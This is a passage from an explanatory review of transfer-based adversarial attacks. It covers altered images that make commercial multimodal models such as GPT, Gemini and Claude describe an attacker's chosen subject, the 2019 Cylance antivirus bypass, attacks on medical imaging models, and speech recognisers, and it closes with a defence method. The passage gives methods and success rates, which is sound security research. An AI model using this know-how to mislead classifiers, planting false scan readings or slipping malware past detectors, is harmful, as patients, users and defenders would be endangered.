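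To score an attack, the researchers had the target model describe both the altered picture and the second picture. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. The attack succeeded on 95% of the pairs for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94% for o1, 78% for Gemini 2.0 and 29% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Claude, the researchers chose a setting that had already worked better on it, so they had some prior feedback from the target.

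The 0.3 threshold is generous. The judge's instructions describe scores between 0.3 and 0.5 as related in theme but not highly similar, and reserve scores from 0.5 upwards for descriptions of the same subject. In a further test on 1,000 images, Li and colleagues reported the results at several thresholds:

| Similarity required | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
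| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

GPT-4o described the attacker's subject about 61% of the time, not 95%. A check against human-chosen keywords gave a similar result. GPT-4o's description matched at least a quarter of the second picture's keywords in 82% of the 100 pairs, but it matched all of them in only 13%.

Even so, the evidence of transfer is stronger here than in the 2022 study, because image degradation can't explain the results. Noise may make a picture of a pizza hard to recognise, but noise alone wouldn't lead a model to mention elephants. An older attack with the same limit on changes to each colour value succeeded on only 2% of the pairs for GPT-4o.

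Smaller alterations succeeded much less often. With a limit of 8 levels, the success rate fell to 82% for GPT-4o, 46% for Gemini and 5% for Claude. With a limit of 4, it was 26%, 11% and 1%.

### Tests on newer models

Most of the same researchers have since repeated the attack on models available in autumn 2026. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 attack succeeds on 40% of pairs for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol and on 85% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI's models were harder to fool than in the first test, and Anthropic's were much easier. The later test used a different judge, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the rise from 29% to 85% for Anthropic's models is too large to dismiss easily.

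An improved version of the attack reached success rates of 60% on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. When Zhao and colleagues added two surrogates of other types, the rates rose to 73%, 75% and 99%. With a limit of 4 levels, every attack they tried was weak against the two GPT-6 models.

In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, a separate group (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used the stricter threshold of 0.5 and 1,000 pairs for each model. The attack success rates were 69.6% on GPT-5.5, 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8. In August 2026 the group tested five newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. The success rate on these averaged 66.7% and was lowest on GPT-5.6 Luna, at 55.7%.

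Their results also give a rough measure of how much being a closed commercial product protects a model. They ran the same attacks on six open models, also treated as unseen targets. The 2025 attack succeeded on 59.2% of pairs for the open models and 34.8% for six closed ones, a difference of 24 points. With their own attack, the rates were 86.3% and 75.0%, and the difference shrank to 11 points. One of their surrogates was a small relative of two of the open models, which probably inflated the open average and so overstated the closed models' advantage.

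Other tests fit the same pattern. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on its successor, Claude 4.7. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) used a different surrogate and a different task, in which attackers altered both a picture and a caption and the target judged whether they matched. Small GPT-5 models resisted these attacks better than small GPT-4.1 models. A maker's newer model may therefore be more or less vulnerable than its predecessor, so testing one version can't replace testing the next.

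All the recent success rates are much lower at a stricter threshold. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports results at a threshold of 0.9, which requires the two descriptions to mean nearly the same thing. Its strongest attack succeeded on 3.8% of pairs for GPT-5.4, 4.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 12.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. These stricter figures matter more when an attacker wants to plant a specific false report, which may need most of the details to be right. The higher rates are more relevant to getting a picture past a filter, since that only requires changing its apparent subject.

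Zhao and colleagues ran their tests through the models' programming interfaces. Consumer products may process pictures differently, but this doesn't always stop the attack. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples from the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one, all three responded to a picture of a pizza by describing elephants and their surroundings. These examples were selected, so they show that the attack can work on consumer products but not how often it does.

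### Why a false description can transfer when a jailbreak does not

These results need not conflict with the failure of image jailbreaks to transfer, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to each model's own connector. Producing a false description requires something different from the connector than a jailbreak does.

To get a false description, the attacker has to make the target's vision encoder represent a pizza as elephants. Jia and colleagues point out that many multimodal models use pretrained encoders such as CLIP and may inherit their weaknesses. Even encoders trained separately have to recognise the same kinds of objects in similar pictures, so they are likely to share some of the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described. Every maker also trains its connector to turn pictures of elephants into text about elephants, so two connectors that work quite differently internally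 can both pass on the false content.

Ordinary pictures don't make a language model drop a refusal, so training doesn't make different connectors pass on in the same way the signal needed for a jailbreak.

If this explanation is right, reasoning should offer a model little protection against a false description, because it starts from a representation that is already wrong. The test results are consistent with this. In 2025 the attack fooled o1, a reasoning model, about as often as GPT-4o. In 2026, at the 0.9 threshold, it fooled Claude Opus 4.6 slightly more often with extended reasoning (15.0%) than without it (12.1%). Zhao and colleagues achieved a 98% success rate on OpenAI's o3, which can also reason about images. In some cases o3's output mentioned odd visual artefacts, but its final answer still described the subject the attacker had chosen.

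Attacks should also transfer better if they add content that many encoders recognise. Li and colleagues found that matching the two pictures as wholes brought their representations in the surrogate models closest together but worked worst on the closed models. Matching random parts of the pictures brought the representations less close together but transferred much better, apparently because it added recognisable detail.

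Commercial models share more features with some public encoders than with others. When the researchers removed one of the three CLIP models, success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 26% to 3%, while success on GPT-4o fell only from 95% to 91%. Removing another reduced success on GPT-4o to 66%. An attacker who doesn't know which public encoder most resembles the target therefore benefits from using several.

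The explanation still needs a direct test. The jailbreak experiments optimised pictures through complete open models, while the 2025 attack used only image encoders, so the method may account for some of the difference in results. A fair comparison would test attacks with both goals, using the same surrogates against the same closed models.

### The correction that opened a bypass

In the image tests, the differences between commercial and public models somewhat reduced the transfer of attacks. But a change that makes a product unlike other models can also give it a weakness of its own, as happened to an antivirus program in 2019.

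CylancePROTECT used a neural network to classify program files as malicious or harmless. Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the security company Skylight Cyber analysed the product and found that its model was strongly biased towards a particular video game. According to SC Media, a security news site, Cylance's programmers had set the product to treat some of the game's files as safe, perhaps because it had been raising false alarms. When the researchers added text from the game to malicious files, without rewriting the malware itself, the product accepted most of them as harmless.

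The researchers studied the target itself and needed no surrogate, so this was not a transfer attack. The product was closed, meaning its maker had not published the model, but outsiders still worked out which features it relied on.

In their own summary, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the researchers claim success with all of the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019 and with close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public vulnerability note, gives the reported rate as about 85% and adds that Cylance's internal tests produced a bypass 50% of the time, but doesn't explain the difference. Even at 50%, an attacker could try another file, and the note concludes that finding a successful bypass would take little effort at either rate.

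According to Loeb's *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (2019), Skylight Cyber published its findings on 18 July 2019 without telling Cylance first. Cylance disputed the researchers' description of the method as a "universal bypass", but acknowledged the weakness and issued an automatic update within three days. For the update, Cylance added tampering checks to the part of the program that reads files, trained the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

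Cylance said that the update had fully solved the problem. The CERT Coordination Center expected it to stop the published bypass and make similar ones harder to find, but thought that an attacker could almost certainly still deceive the classifier through the remaining features. It based this view on how easily researchers had deceived neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes deception harder.

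The bypass affected at least two Cylance products, CylancePROTECT and Cylance Smart Antivirus, according to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities. There is no sign that the same game text worked against another company's detector, and little reason to expect it to, because the weakness came from Cylance's own treatment of that game. Packt Hub reports that the researchers claimed they could analyse any AI-based product of this kind and find a comparable bias. The CERT Coordination Center also thought the method of analysis would probably work on other detectors, but neither account describes a test on one.

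An attacker who had found the bypass once could use it against any Cylance customer who had not yet received the update, so it made little difference to Cylance's customers whether it would also work on a competitor's product. A test using attacks prepared on public malware detectors would probably have missed the bypass, because there was no reason to expect those detectors to share Cylance's bias towards the game.

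## Medical image analysis

The researchers who tested commercial classifiers couldn't tell which part of a product's customisation protected it, because they didn't know how the products were built. In medical imaging, researchers have built both the surrogate and the target themselves and changed one thing at a time. They can therefore compare training on private scans with starting from public weights, two choices open to any maker.

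### Three tasks and a divided collection

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, trained networks for three tasks: checking retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease serious enough for referral, recognising 14 conditions in chest X-rays, and detecting the spread of breast cancer in small patches of lymph-node slides. For each task they used two common network designs, Inception-v3 and Densenet-121. Some networks began with random weights and others with weights already trained on ImageNet, a public collection of everyday photographs.

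To simulate a developer that keeps its training data private, the researchers randomly split the patients in each collection into two halves. They trained the target model on one half and the surrogate on the same half, the other half, or only part of the other half. The attacker could not query the target, aimed to cause any error rather than a specific one, and could change each pixel by at most 1% of its range. The researchers used two standard attacks and averaged the results.

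They measured the damage by the target's AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the model tends to rank images the wrong way round. A low AUC under attack therefore indicates strong transfer, but it isn't a transfer success rate. When the researchers shuffled the same alterations among the pixels, the AUC fell by at most 0.01, so image degradation explains very little of the drops reported below.

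### Starting from the same public weights

In the first comparison, the surrogate and target models learned from the same scans and differed only in their starting weights or design. The figures are the target's AUC.

| Design | Target's start | Surrogate's start | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ImageNet | – | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack | random | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
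| Same | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same | random | random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | ImageNet | random | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Same | random | ImageNet | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Different | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different | random | random | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | ImageNet | random | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Different | random | ImageNet | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

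On retinal photographs, an attack built on one ImageNet-pretrained model made another of the same design rank practically every healthy eye as more diseased than every diseased one. The attack did much less damage between models trained from random starting weights. The pattern was the same for chest X-rays.

Attacks on retinal photographs lost most of their effect when the attacker guessed the target model's starting weights wrongly. A pretrained target kept an AUC of at least 0.80 against attacks built on a randomly initialised surrogate. But this is a weak defence, because an attacker can prepare one surrogate of each kind, and ImageNet weights are the obvious first guess.

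For the lymph-node models, by contrast, pretraining made attacks between models of the same design less effective and made little difference between different designs. Bortsova and colleagues point out that pretraining also did not improve accuracy on this task, whereas it improved accuracy most on retinal photographs, where transfer also rose most. They suggest that models that benefit more from ImageNet pretraining also retain more of that pretraining. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from three tasks.

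### Training on different patients

For the second comparison, every model had a random start, and the target always learned from the first half of the patients.

| Design | Surrogate's training data | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same | same half | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | other half | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same | part of other half | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
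| Different | same half | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | other half | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different | part of other half | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Training the attacker's and target's models on separate data weakened the attack on all three tasks when the models had the same design. When the designs differed, separate data clearly weakened the attack further only on retinal photographs. On X-rays and lymph-node slides, the difference in design had already removed most of the attack's effect. Halving the number of images available to the attacker weakened the attack on retinal photographs and X-rays but not on lymph-node slides.

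The two halves came from the same collection, with the same mix of cameras and labelling. A hospital's own scans would usually differ more from public ones than these halves did from each other, so private data may protect a real product better than the table suggests.

The last experiment comes closest to the situation of the many makers who combine private scans with public weights. The target models were trained on a tenth of the first half of the data (about 3,900 retinal photographs, for example), and the surrogates on all of the other half. When both started from ImageNet weights and shared an architecture, the attack still reduced the retina model's AUC from 0.88 to 0.13. With different architectures, the AUC fell to 0.45. The shared starting weights still helped the attack even though the training data were separate. The same attack was much weaker on X-rays (0.69 to 0.58) and lymph-node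 slides (0.79 to 0.73).

The attack barely affected targets with random starts, but the retina model is weak evidence that a random start protects a system. Its AUC was only 0.61 before the attack and 0.60 after it, so it had hardly learned the task. The lymph-node model is better evidence, since its AUC was 0.81 without an attack and still 0.78 under one. Because these targets were trained on small, separate datasets, the experiment doesn't show how well a model would resist attack if it started from public weights and was trained on a large private collection. A well-funded maker would choose that combination.

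### What private scans leave in place

The early stages of a network respond to simple patterns in a scan, such as edges and textures, and later stages combine these into something closer to a diagnosis. A model that starts from public weights can already detect many of the simple patterns, so further training may change its early stages only a little. Although the hospital's scans are private, its model's early stages may remain largely the same as those of any other model that started from the same weights, including the attacker's. On the gradient account, the two models' gradients would then point in more similar directions.

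Bortsova and colleagues consider two versions of this explanation. Identical starting weights may lead two networks to learn similar features, or the networks may retain features they learned from ImageNet. Identical weights can't be the full explanation, because ImageNet pretraining also increased transfer between Inception-v3 and Densenet-121 on two of the three tasks, and networks with different designs can't share weights. The researchers did not examine which stages of the networks had stayed the same.

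If this is right, a maker gains little protection from hiding its training data if it uses well-known weights. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) supports that conclusion for machine vision in general. It reports more than 20,000 comparisons that varied what the attacker knew about models fine-tuned from public backbones (pretrained networks that supply most of a model's image processing). Attackers who had only the backbone's weights did as well as those who knew every detail of the target's training. Attackers may not need medical images either. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* reports that ordinary photographs were enough to compute a single pattern that misled classifiers of skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. That result does not show whether an attacker can do without the target's weights.

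### Medical foundation models

Since those experiments, makers have increasingly used foundation models, which are large base models intended for many tasks. As a result, a larger part of each product is shared with other products.

In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) prepared their attack on the model a medical product was probably built from, rather than on one that merely resembles the product. That model was SAM, the Segment Anything Model, a public model that outlines objects in ordinary pictures. The target was a version of SAM adapted to outline organs in abdominal CT images. Its makers had fine-tuned the image encoder with LoRA, which leaves the public weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones, and had retrained the part that draws the outlines. The attackers used the original SAM to work out how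 to alter the images, and used neither the target nor its training set.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is 100 when the model's outlines match the true ones exactly and 0 when they don't overlap. Without an attack, the adapted model scored 81.88. A standard attack reduced this to 40.83, and the researchers' own attack reduced it to 5.22. The alterations to the images could be about four times as large as those of Bortsova and colleagues, so the damage in the two studies isn't comparable.

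Adapting SAM to CT images gave some protection from the standard attack, which disturbed the adapted model's internal representation much less than SAM's own. There was no such gap for a SAM adapted to find camouflaged animals in ordinary photographs. But the protection depended on the attacker ignoring the adaptation. Xia and colleagues assumed that fine-tuning had changed every layer in unknown ways, and added random noise to imitate those changes while preparing the attack. This step alone reduced the Dice score to 6.34.

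Full fine-tuning, a heavier form of training than LoRA, did not stop an attack from transferring in one non-medical test. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) included a model with a fully fine-tuned encoder for mapping roads in satellite pictures. The model found 67.9% of the roads without an attack and 20.0% under an attack prepared on SAM.

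Other makers use a public encoder unchanged and train only a small classifier on its output. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, tested this arrangement with seven encoders for tissue slides. They computed one faint, fixed pattern using the encoder UNI2-h and added it to slides of colorectal tissue in nine classes. Accuracy with UNI2-h fell to 12.27%, close to guessing. The attackers had full access to the encoder but none to the classifier, which could not identify the tissue from the encoder's corrupted output.

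The same pattern also worked on encoders that other groups had developed. Accuracy fell from 97.23% to 25.52% with Virchow2 and from 96.42% to 48.69% with Prov-GigaPath. On a different collection of slides, with six classes, accuracy fell by only about 20% across the encoders. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that patterns prepared on several encoders damaged other encoders more evenly, but did less damage to each encoder used in the preparation.

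The older warning about public starting weights therefore applies to these models, perhaps more strongly. Separate training data looks less reassuring than it did before, because the slide encoders shared a serious weakness despite being developed separately. None of the newer studies varies data and starting weights separately, so they can't show how much of the shared weakness comes from similar slides and how much from similar designs and training methods.

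Models that answer questions about medical images also appear vulnerable. In *When Background Matters* (2026), a transferred attack on 100 chest X-rays led one of them, BioMedLLaMA-Vision, to choose a wrong class more than 90% of the time. The model may also make some of these mistakes on unaltered X-rays.

That problem is much worse in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026), which reports transfer rates of 91.1% to 93.4% between vision transformers, a newer family of image networks, on four medical image collections. The study used ImageNet models with no training on medical images and counted every misclassified image as a successful attack. A network that has never learned to tell tissue types apart would probably misclassify most of the images even without an attack, so the rates do not show how a model adapted to medical images would behave.

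A hospital also can't assume that a shared component is safe for one use because it passed a robustness test for another. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) gives this warning about tokenizers, which convert a scan into a sequence of codes for other models to use. It also warns that some defences look robust only until an attacker adapts to them.

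### Who could alter a scan

All these attacks change the digital image after the scanner produces it and before the model processes it. Bortsova and colleagues distinguish two groups who might be able to do this.

Insiders already handle the images. A clinic could alter a scan to justify a more expensive treatment or an unnecessary referral, and a company could bias the results of a trial that it will submit to a regulator. Outsiders would have to break into the acquisition system, a workstation, a viewer or the server that stores the images. Hospital security is often poor, and DICOM, the standard format for exchanging medical images, dates from before cybersecurity was a concern. In 2020 the security company CybelAngel found more than 45 million medical images openly accessible on over 2,000 servers. Someone who can copy an image from a server can't necessarily replace it, so this finding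 is stronger evidence of a privacy risk than of a risk of altered scans.

Researchers disagree about how serious the threat is. Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2018 and 2019 that medicine is unusually exposed because healthcare fraud is profitable and the technical infrastructure is weak. Ma and colleagues concluded that medical models are easier to attack than models of ordinary photographs, since much smaller alterations were enough. Bortsova and colleagues reply that Ma and colleagues based this conclusion on white-box attacks. In their own transfer tests, alterations became visible before they reached their full effect, and even those at the 1% limit left faint traces on X-rays. However, Bortsova and colleagues judged visibility themselves, and they recommend a blinded study with medical experts.

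A dishonest clinic also has simpler options, such as entering a false diagnostic code, which Bortsova and colleagues describe as an existing form of fraud. They think an altered image could be harder to detect. This would matter most where only an insurer's software checks the image. In a hospital, a radiologist who reads the scan independently should still see the tumour, because the alteration is designed to leave the picture looking the same. The radiologist's reading would then conflict with the model's, and the model's error would harm the patient only if the radiologist deferred to it or never opened the scan.

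The insider is thus the more plausible attacker, and keeping the training data private may help least against him. Bortsova and colleagues claim a benefit from private data only against outsiders who can't obtain it, but someone at a hospital that supplied the scans may have a copy.

For products whose users have both a motive and an opportunity to alter images, they recommend explicit defences first. They suggest that, as a supplement, makers disclose less about a product's design and rely less on standard networks, public data and pretraining, but still publish how they evaluated it. Avoiding pretraining would have lowered the retina model's AUC by 0.08 with plenty of training data and by 0.27 with little, but would not have lowered the lymph-node model's.

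## Speech recognition

In medical imaging, networks that started from the same public weights often shared weaknesses even when they were trained on data from different patients. Speech recognition seemed safer at first, because in early tests an altered recording that made one recogniser output the attacker's chosen sentence almost never did the same to another. Attacks transferred well in later tests, but those tests used more closely related models and mostly counted any transcription error as a success.

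### From waveform to text

In *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs*, a survey of attacks on voice systems, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) describe how a typical recogniser of the time turned sound into text:

1. A microphone records the sound as a waveform, which is a long list of numbers.
2. Preprocessing finds the stretches that contain speech and removes high frequencies.
3. Feature extraction cuts the speech into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds and reduces each frame to a short list of numbers. The most common method, known as MFCC, measures the strength of each frequency, adjusts the result to resemble human hearing and keeps the most informative components. Engineers wrote these rules by hand, so this stage involves no learning.
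4. A neural network estimates, for each frame, how likely each character is. This was often a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier frames.
5. A decoder searches for the most likely text and merges repeated characters, so that "llo-ockk" becomes "lock".

Each stage gives attackers another target. Some attacks exploit differences between human hearing and the hand-written feature extraction stage, and they transfer well because many products share that stage. According to Abdullah and colleagues, one such attack worked on 12 voice systems. However, Olivier and Raj (2022) found in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* that another attack of this kind did little harm until the change to the audio was easy to hear.

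The dispute about transfer concerns attacks that use a surrogate's gradients to alter a recording, as in the image experiments.

### Chosen sentences that did not transfer

Abdullah and colleagues trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser, on the same audiobook recordings. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The researchers took 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and altered them to make one copy output an unrelated sentence, such as "open the door". This produced 17,243 recordings that worked on the copy they were made for. None of them made another copy output the chosen sentence or even include it among its ten most likely transcripts.

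The result was the same when the researchers trained the copies with identical seeds. They attribute this to graphics processors, whose calculations vary slightly between runs, so identical training still produces different models. They also tried a second algorithm, which could push recordings further past the surrogate's decision boundary. It produced about 240,000 more altered recordings, and again none transferred.

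Some attacks transferred when the chosen sentence was very close to the original. When the attacker aimed for the surrogate's second most likely transcript, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" instead of "Mary had a little lamb", 6.5% of the weaker alterations and 40% of the stronger ones also worked on other copies. For the third most likely transcript, the rates were 3% and 31%.

These rates count only exact matches with the attacker's sentence. A recording that made another copy output nonsense would have counted as a failed attack, so the zeros do not show that the other copies transcribed the speech correctly.

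### Which stages reduced transfer

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, tried to find out why attacks transfer so poorly between speech recognisers by changing one part of the recogniser at a time. With DeepSpeech, the transfer success rate stayed at zero whatever they changed. They then built a much smaller recogniser, with about 250,000 weights, for the spoken digits from one to nine.

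The researchers trained five copies in the same way and altered recordings so that one copy output a chosen wrong digit. In 42% of cases, another copy output the same wrong digit. They then made each of the following changes separately and retrained the copies.

| Change to the recogniser | Transfer success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Pictures of handwritten digits instead of speech | 19% |
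| Learned layers instead of MFCC | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of recurrent network | 88% |
| One label per recording instead of a sequence of characters | 99% |
| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| Longer sequences of words | 4% |

The form of the output made the largest difference to whether attacks transferred. To transfer, an attack on a sentence has to produce the right characters throughout the recording, and a few wrong frames can change the meaning. If each word transferred independently 42% of the time, a five-word sentence would transfer only about 1.3% of the time (0.42⁵). Words in real sentences do not transfer independently, but the calculation shows how quickly a moderate per-word rate can fall towards zero over a whole sentence.

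Attacks on pictures transferred less well than attacks on speech, so sound itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle to transfer. But the researchers had to unroll each picture into a single line of pixels and pass it through stages designed for audio, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about ordinary image classifiers.

Hand-written features and recurrent networks both reduced transfer, but many newer recognisers have dropped one or both. OpenAI's Whisper replaces the recurrent network with a Transformer, the design behind most language models. Meta's wav2vec 2.0 does the same, and takes the raw waveform as its input instead of hand-written features. Current products may therefore lack some of the protection that Abdullah and colleagues measured on a tiny digit recogniser.

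### Successful transfer to commercial services

In *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report that recordings prepared on DeepSpeech with a gradient-based method also fooled commercial services, including Microsoft's Bing speech service. The researchers knew neither the services' design nor their training data. They released examples, and they reject the conclusion that targeted attacks almost never transfer.

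They think the earlier recordings failed to transfer because they probably contained only weak features of the chosen phrase, and that nothing inherent in speech recognition prevents transfer. A surrogate can assign high confidence to a transcript because of details in the recording that don't affect other systems. If so, pushing a recording further past the surrogate's decision boundary wouldn't necessarily help it transfer, which would fit the failure of the 240,000 recordings. Recognisable detail also helped Li and colleagues' image attacks to transfer.

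The counterexamples show that targeted attacks can transfer between unrelated recognisers. They don't establish on their own how often this happens, so the rate for a typical attack could still be low.

Abdullah and colleagues had already discussed another exception. An attack called CommanderSong, prepared on the open-source recogniser Kaldi, had worked on the commercial service iFlytek but not on DeepSpeech. They thought iFlytek was probably using a fine-tuned version of the same Kaldi model. They suggested, but did not test, that attacks may transfer between a pretrained model and models fine-tuned from it because fine-tuning changes the decision boundaries only a little.

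### Recognisers with a common ancestor

Olivier and Raj compared related and unrelated recognisers, using word error rate to measure the damage. Word error rate compares a transcript with a reference text. It counts the words that the recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divides the total by the number of words in the reference (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert any number of extra words. If someone says "close the door" and the transcript reads "thank you all for watching today", the recogniser has substituted three words and inserted three more, so the word error rate is 6/3, or 200%.

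Olivier and Raj scored untargeted attacks by the transcript's error rate against what the speaker had said, so a high rate meant success. They scored targeted attacks against the sentence the attacker wanted transcribed, so success meant a low rate.

Targeted attacks barely transferred between a recurrent recogniser and a separately trained Transformer. The word error rate against the attacker's sentence was 96% in one direction and 108% in the other. Between two recognisers fine-tuned from the same wav2vec 2.0 model, the rates were 48% and 61%, so the target often produced much of the attacker's sentence but not all of it.

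Untargeted attacks also affected the related models more, raising their word error rates to 80% and 84%, compared with 14% and 34% for the unrelated models. Without an attack, all of these recognisers had word error rates below 7%.

An attack made on a pretrained speech model can also work on recognisers fine-tuned from it. Wav2vec 2.0 first learns from speech without transcripts (self-supervised pretraining), and developers then fine-tune it to produce text. Olivier and Raj altered recordings to disturb the internal representation of the pretrained model, which had not yet been fine-tuned. At the stronger of two settings, the altered recordings raised the word error rates of the model's two fine-tuned versions to 82% and 96%.

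A targeted attack transferred partly even without shared starting weights, from a larger wav2vec 2.0 recogniser to a smaller one with a different architecture. The word error rate against the attacker's sentence was 63%, compared with 91% in the other direction. The medical networks showed a similar pattern.

*Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* and *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) also report targeted attacks that transfer between self-supervised recognisers. The first paper describes such models as "uniquely affected".

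### From a public base model to private descendants

In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested a common commercial arrangement, in which a company fine-tunes a public recogniser on its own recordings and keeps the result private. They used four base models: two versions of Whisper, a large wav2vec 2.0 and Meta's MMS. They fine-tuned each separately on about 30 hours of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, which gave 12 target models.

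The attacker had full access to the base model but couldn't query the target. The attack was untargeted, and the researchers fed the altered files directly into the recognisers. The speech had at least about 500 times as much energy as the alteration. The alteration could be faintly audible as a hiss in the pauses, but the altered speech scored 0.97 out of 1 on an automatic measure of intelligibility.

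On average, the attack raised the fine-tuned models' word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. Rates under attack ranged from 68.4% for one of the Whisper models on Polish to 110.0% for the other on Arabic. These figures measure average damage to transcripts, not the share of attacks that succeeded.

Ordinary noise does far less damage than the attack. In a separate test on Polish, the researchers added a babble of voices with about 16 times the energy of the attack's alteration. The babble raised the error rates of three fine-tuned models by 3 to 10 percentage points, whereas the attack raised them by more than 70.

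The type of error depended on the recogniser. Whisper predicts each word partly from the words it has already produced, so when the sound is unclear it can repeat itself or write fluent text unrelated to the recording. In one example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching. Wav2vec 2.0 and MMS mostly replaced or dropped words, or broke them into fragments. Whisper's errors may be harder to notice because a reader who hasn't heard the recording can't tell that a fluent transcript is wrong.

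Whisper learned from speech with transcripts, so strong untargeted transfer isn't limited to self-supervised models.

#### How much fine-tuning helped

Fine-tuning gave some protection. When the researchers ran the same attacks on the base models, the average word error rate rose 111 percentage points, from 24.5% to about 136%, compared with a rise of 76 points for the fine-tuned models. Nafez and colleagues describe the transferred attack as nearly as strong as a white-box attack on the private model. But they report white-box results only for models trained with a defence, so there is no direct comparison for ordinary fine-tuned models.

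Fine-tuning on more data added little protection against attacks. The researchers fine-tuned one Whisper model and the wav2vec 2.0 model on up to 1,000 hours of speech from the Polish parliament. Accuracy on unaltered speech kept improving, but between 30 and 1,000 hours the error rate under attack fell by only 4 to 5 percentage points and remained at about 82%. The test covered one language and a single pass through the data. Still, a company would be unwise to assume that a large private collection of recordings protects it from attacks prepared on its base model.

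### Training against attacks on the base model

The usual defence, adversarial training on attacks against the target model, reduced the average word error rate under the transferred attack from 92.6% to 42.8%. Nafez and colleagues argue that this training wastes effort because it tries to protect the model against every small alteration, but an attacker who has only the base model can find only alterations that work on that model. Their own method combines three measures.

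The developer prepares the training attacks on the unchanged public base model, as the attacker would. According to the gradient account, this should make the target less sensitive to changes in the directions of the base model's gradients.

To keep the target model's internal representations stable when a recording is altered, the developer adds a penalty proportional to ‖h_t(x + δ) − h_b(x)‖². This is the squared distance between the target's representation of the altered recording, h_t(x + δ), and the base model's representation of the original, h_b(x), where x is the recording and δ the alteration. Because h_b is fixed, giving every recording the same representation would not eliminate the penalty.

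**Mixed gradients.** The developer also prepares some attacks using gradients from both models. The search for an alteration relies mostly on the base model's gradient at first, then gradually gives the target's gradient more weight until the two count equally. These attacks tend to work on both models, so they resemble what an attacker with a better surrogate might find.

For each training step, a random choice decides whether the attack uses the base model alone or both models. If L is the ordinary transcription loss, f_t the target, y the correct text and d the number of values in the representation, training minimises

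L(f_t(x), y) + 4 L(f_t(x + δ), y) + (2.5/d) ‖h_t(x + δ) − h_b(x)‖²

The first term preserves accuracy on ordinary speech, the second teaches the model to transcribe altered speech, and the third keeps the representation stable.

The full method reduced the average word error rate under attack to 27.8%. It raised the rate on unaltered speech from 16.4% to 18.9%, compared with 20.3% for ordinary adversarial training. Each pass through the training data took about 12 times as long as in ordinary fine-tuning, but the method doesn't slow the finished recogniser.

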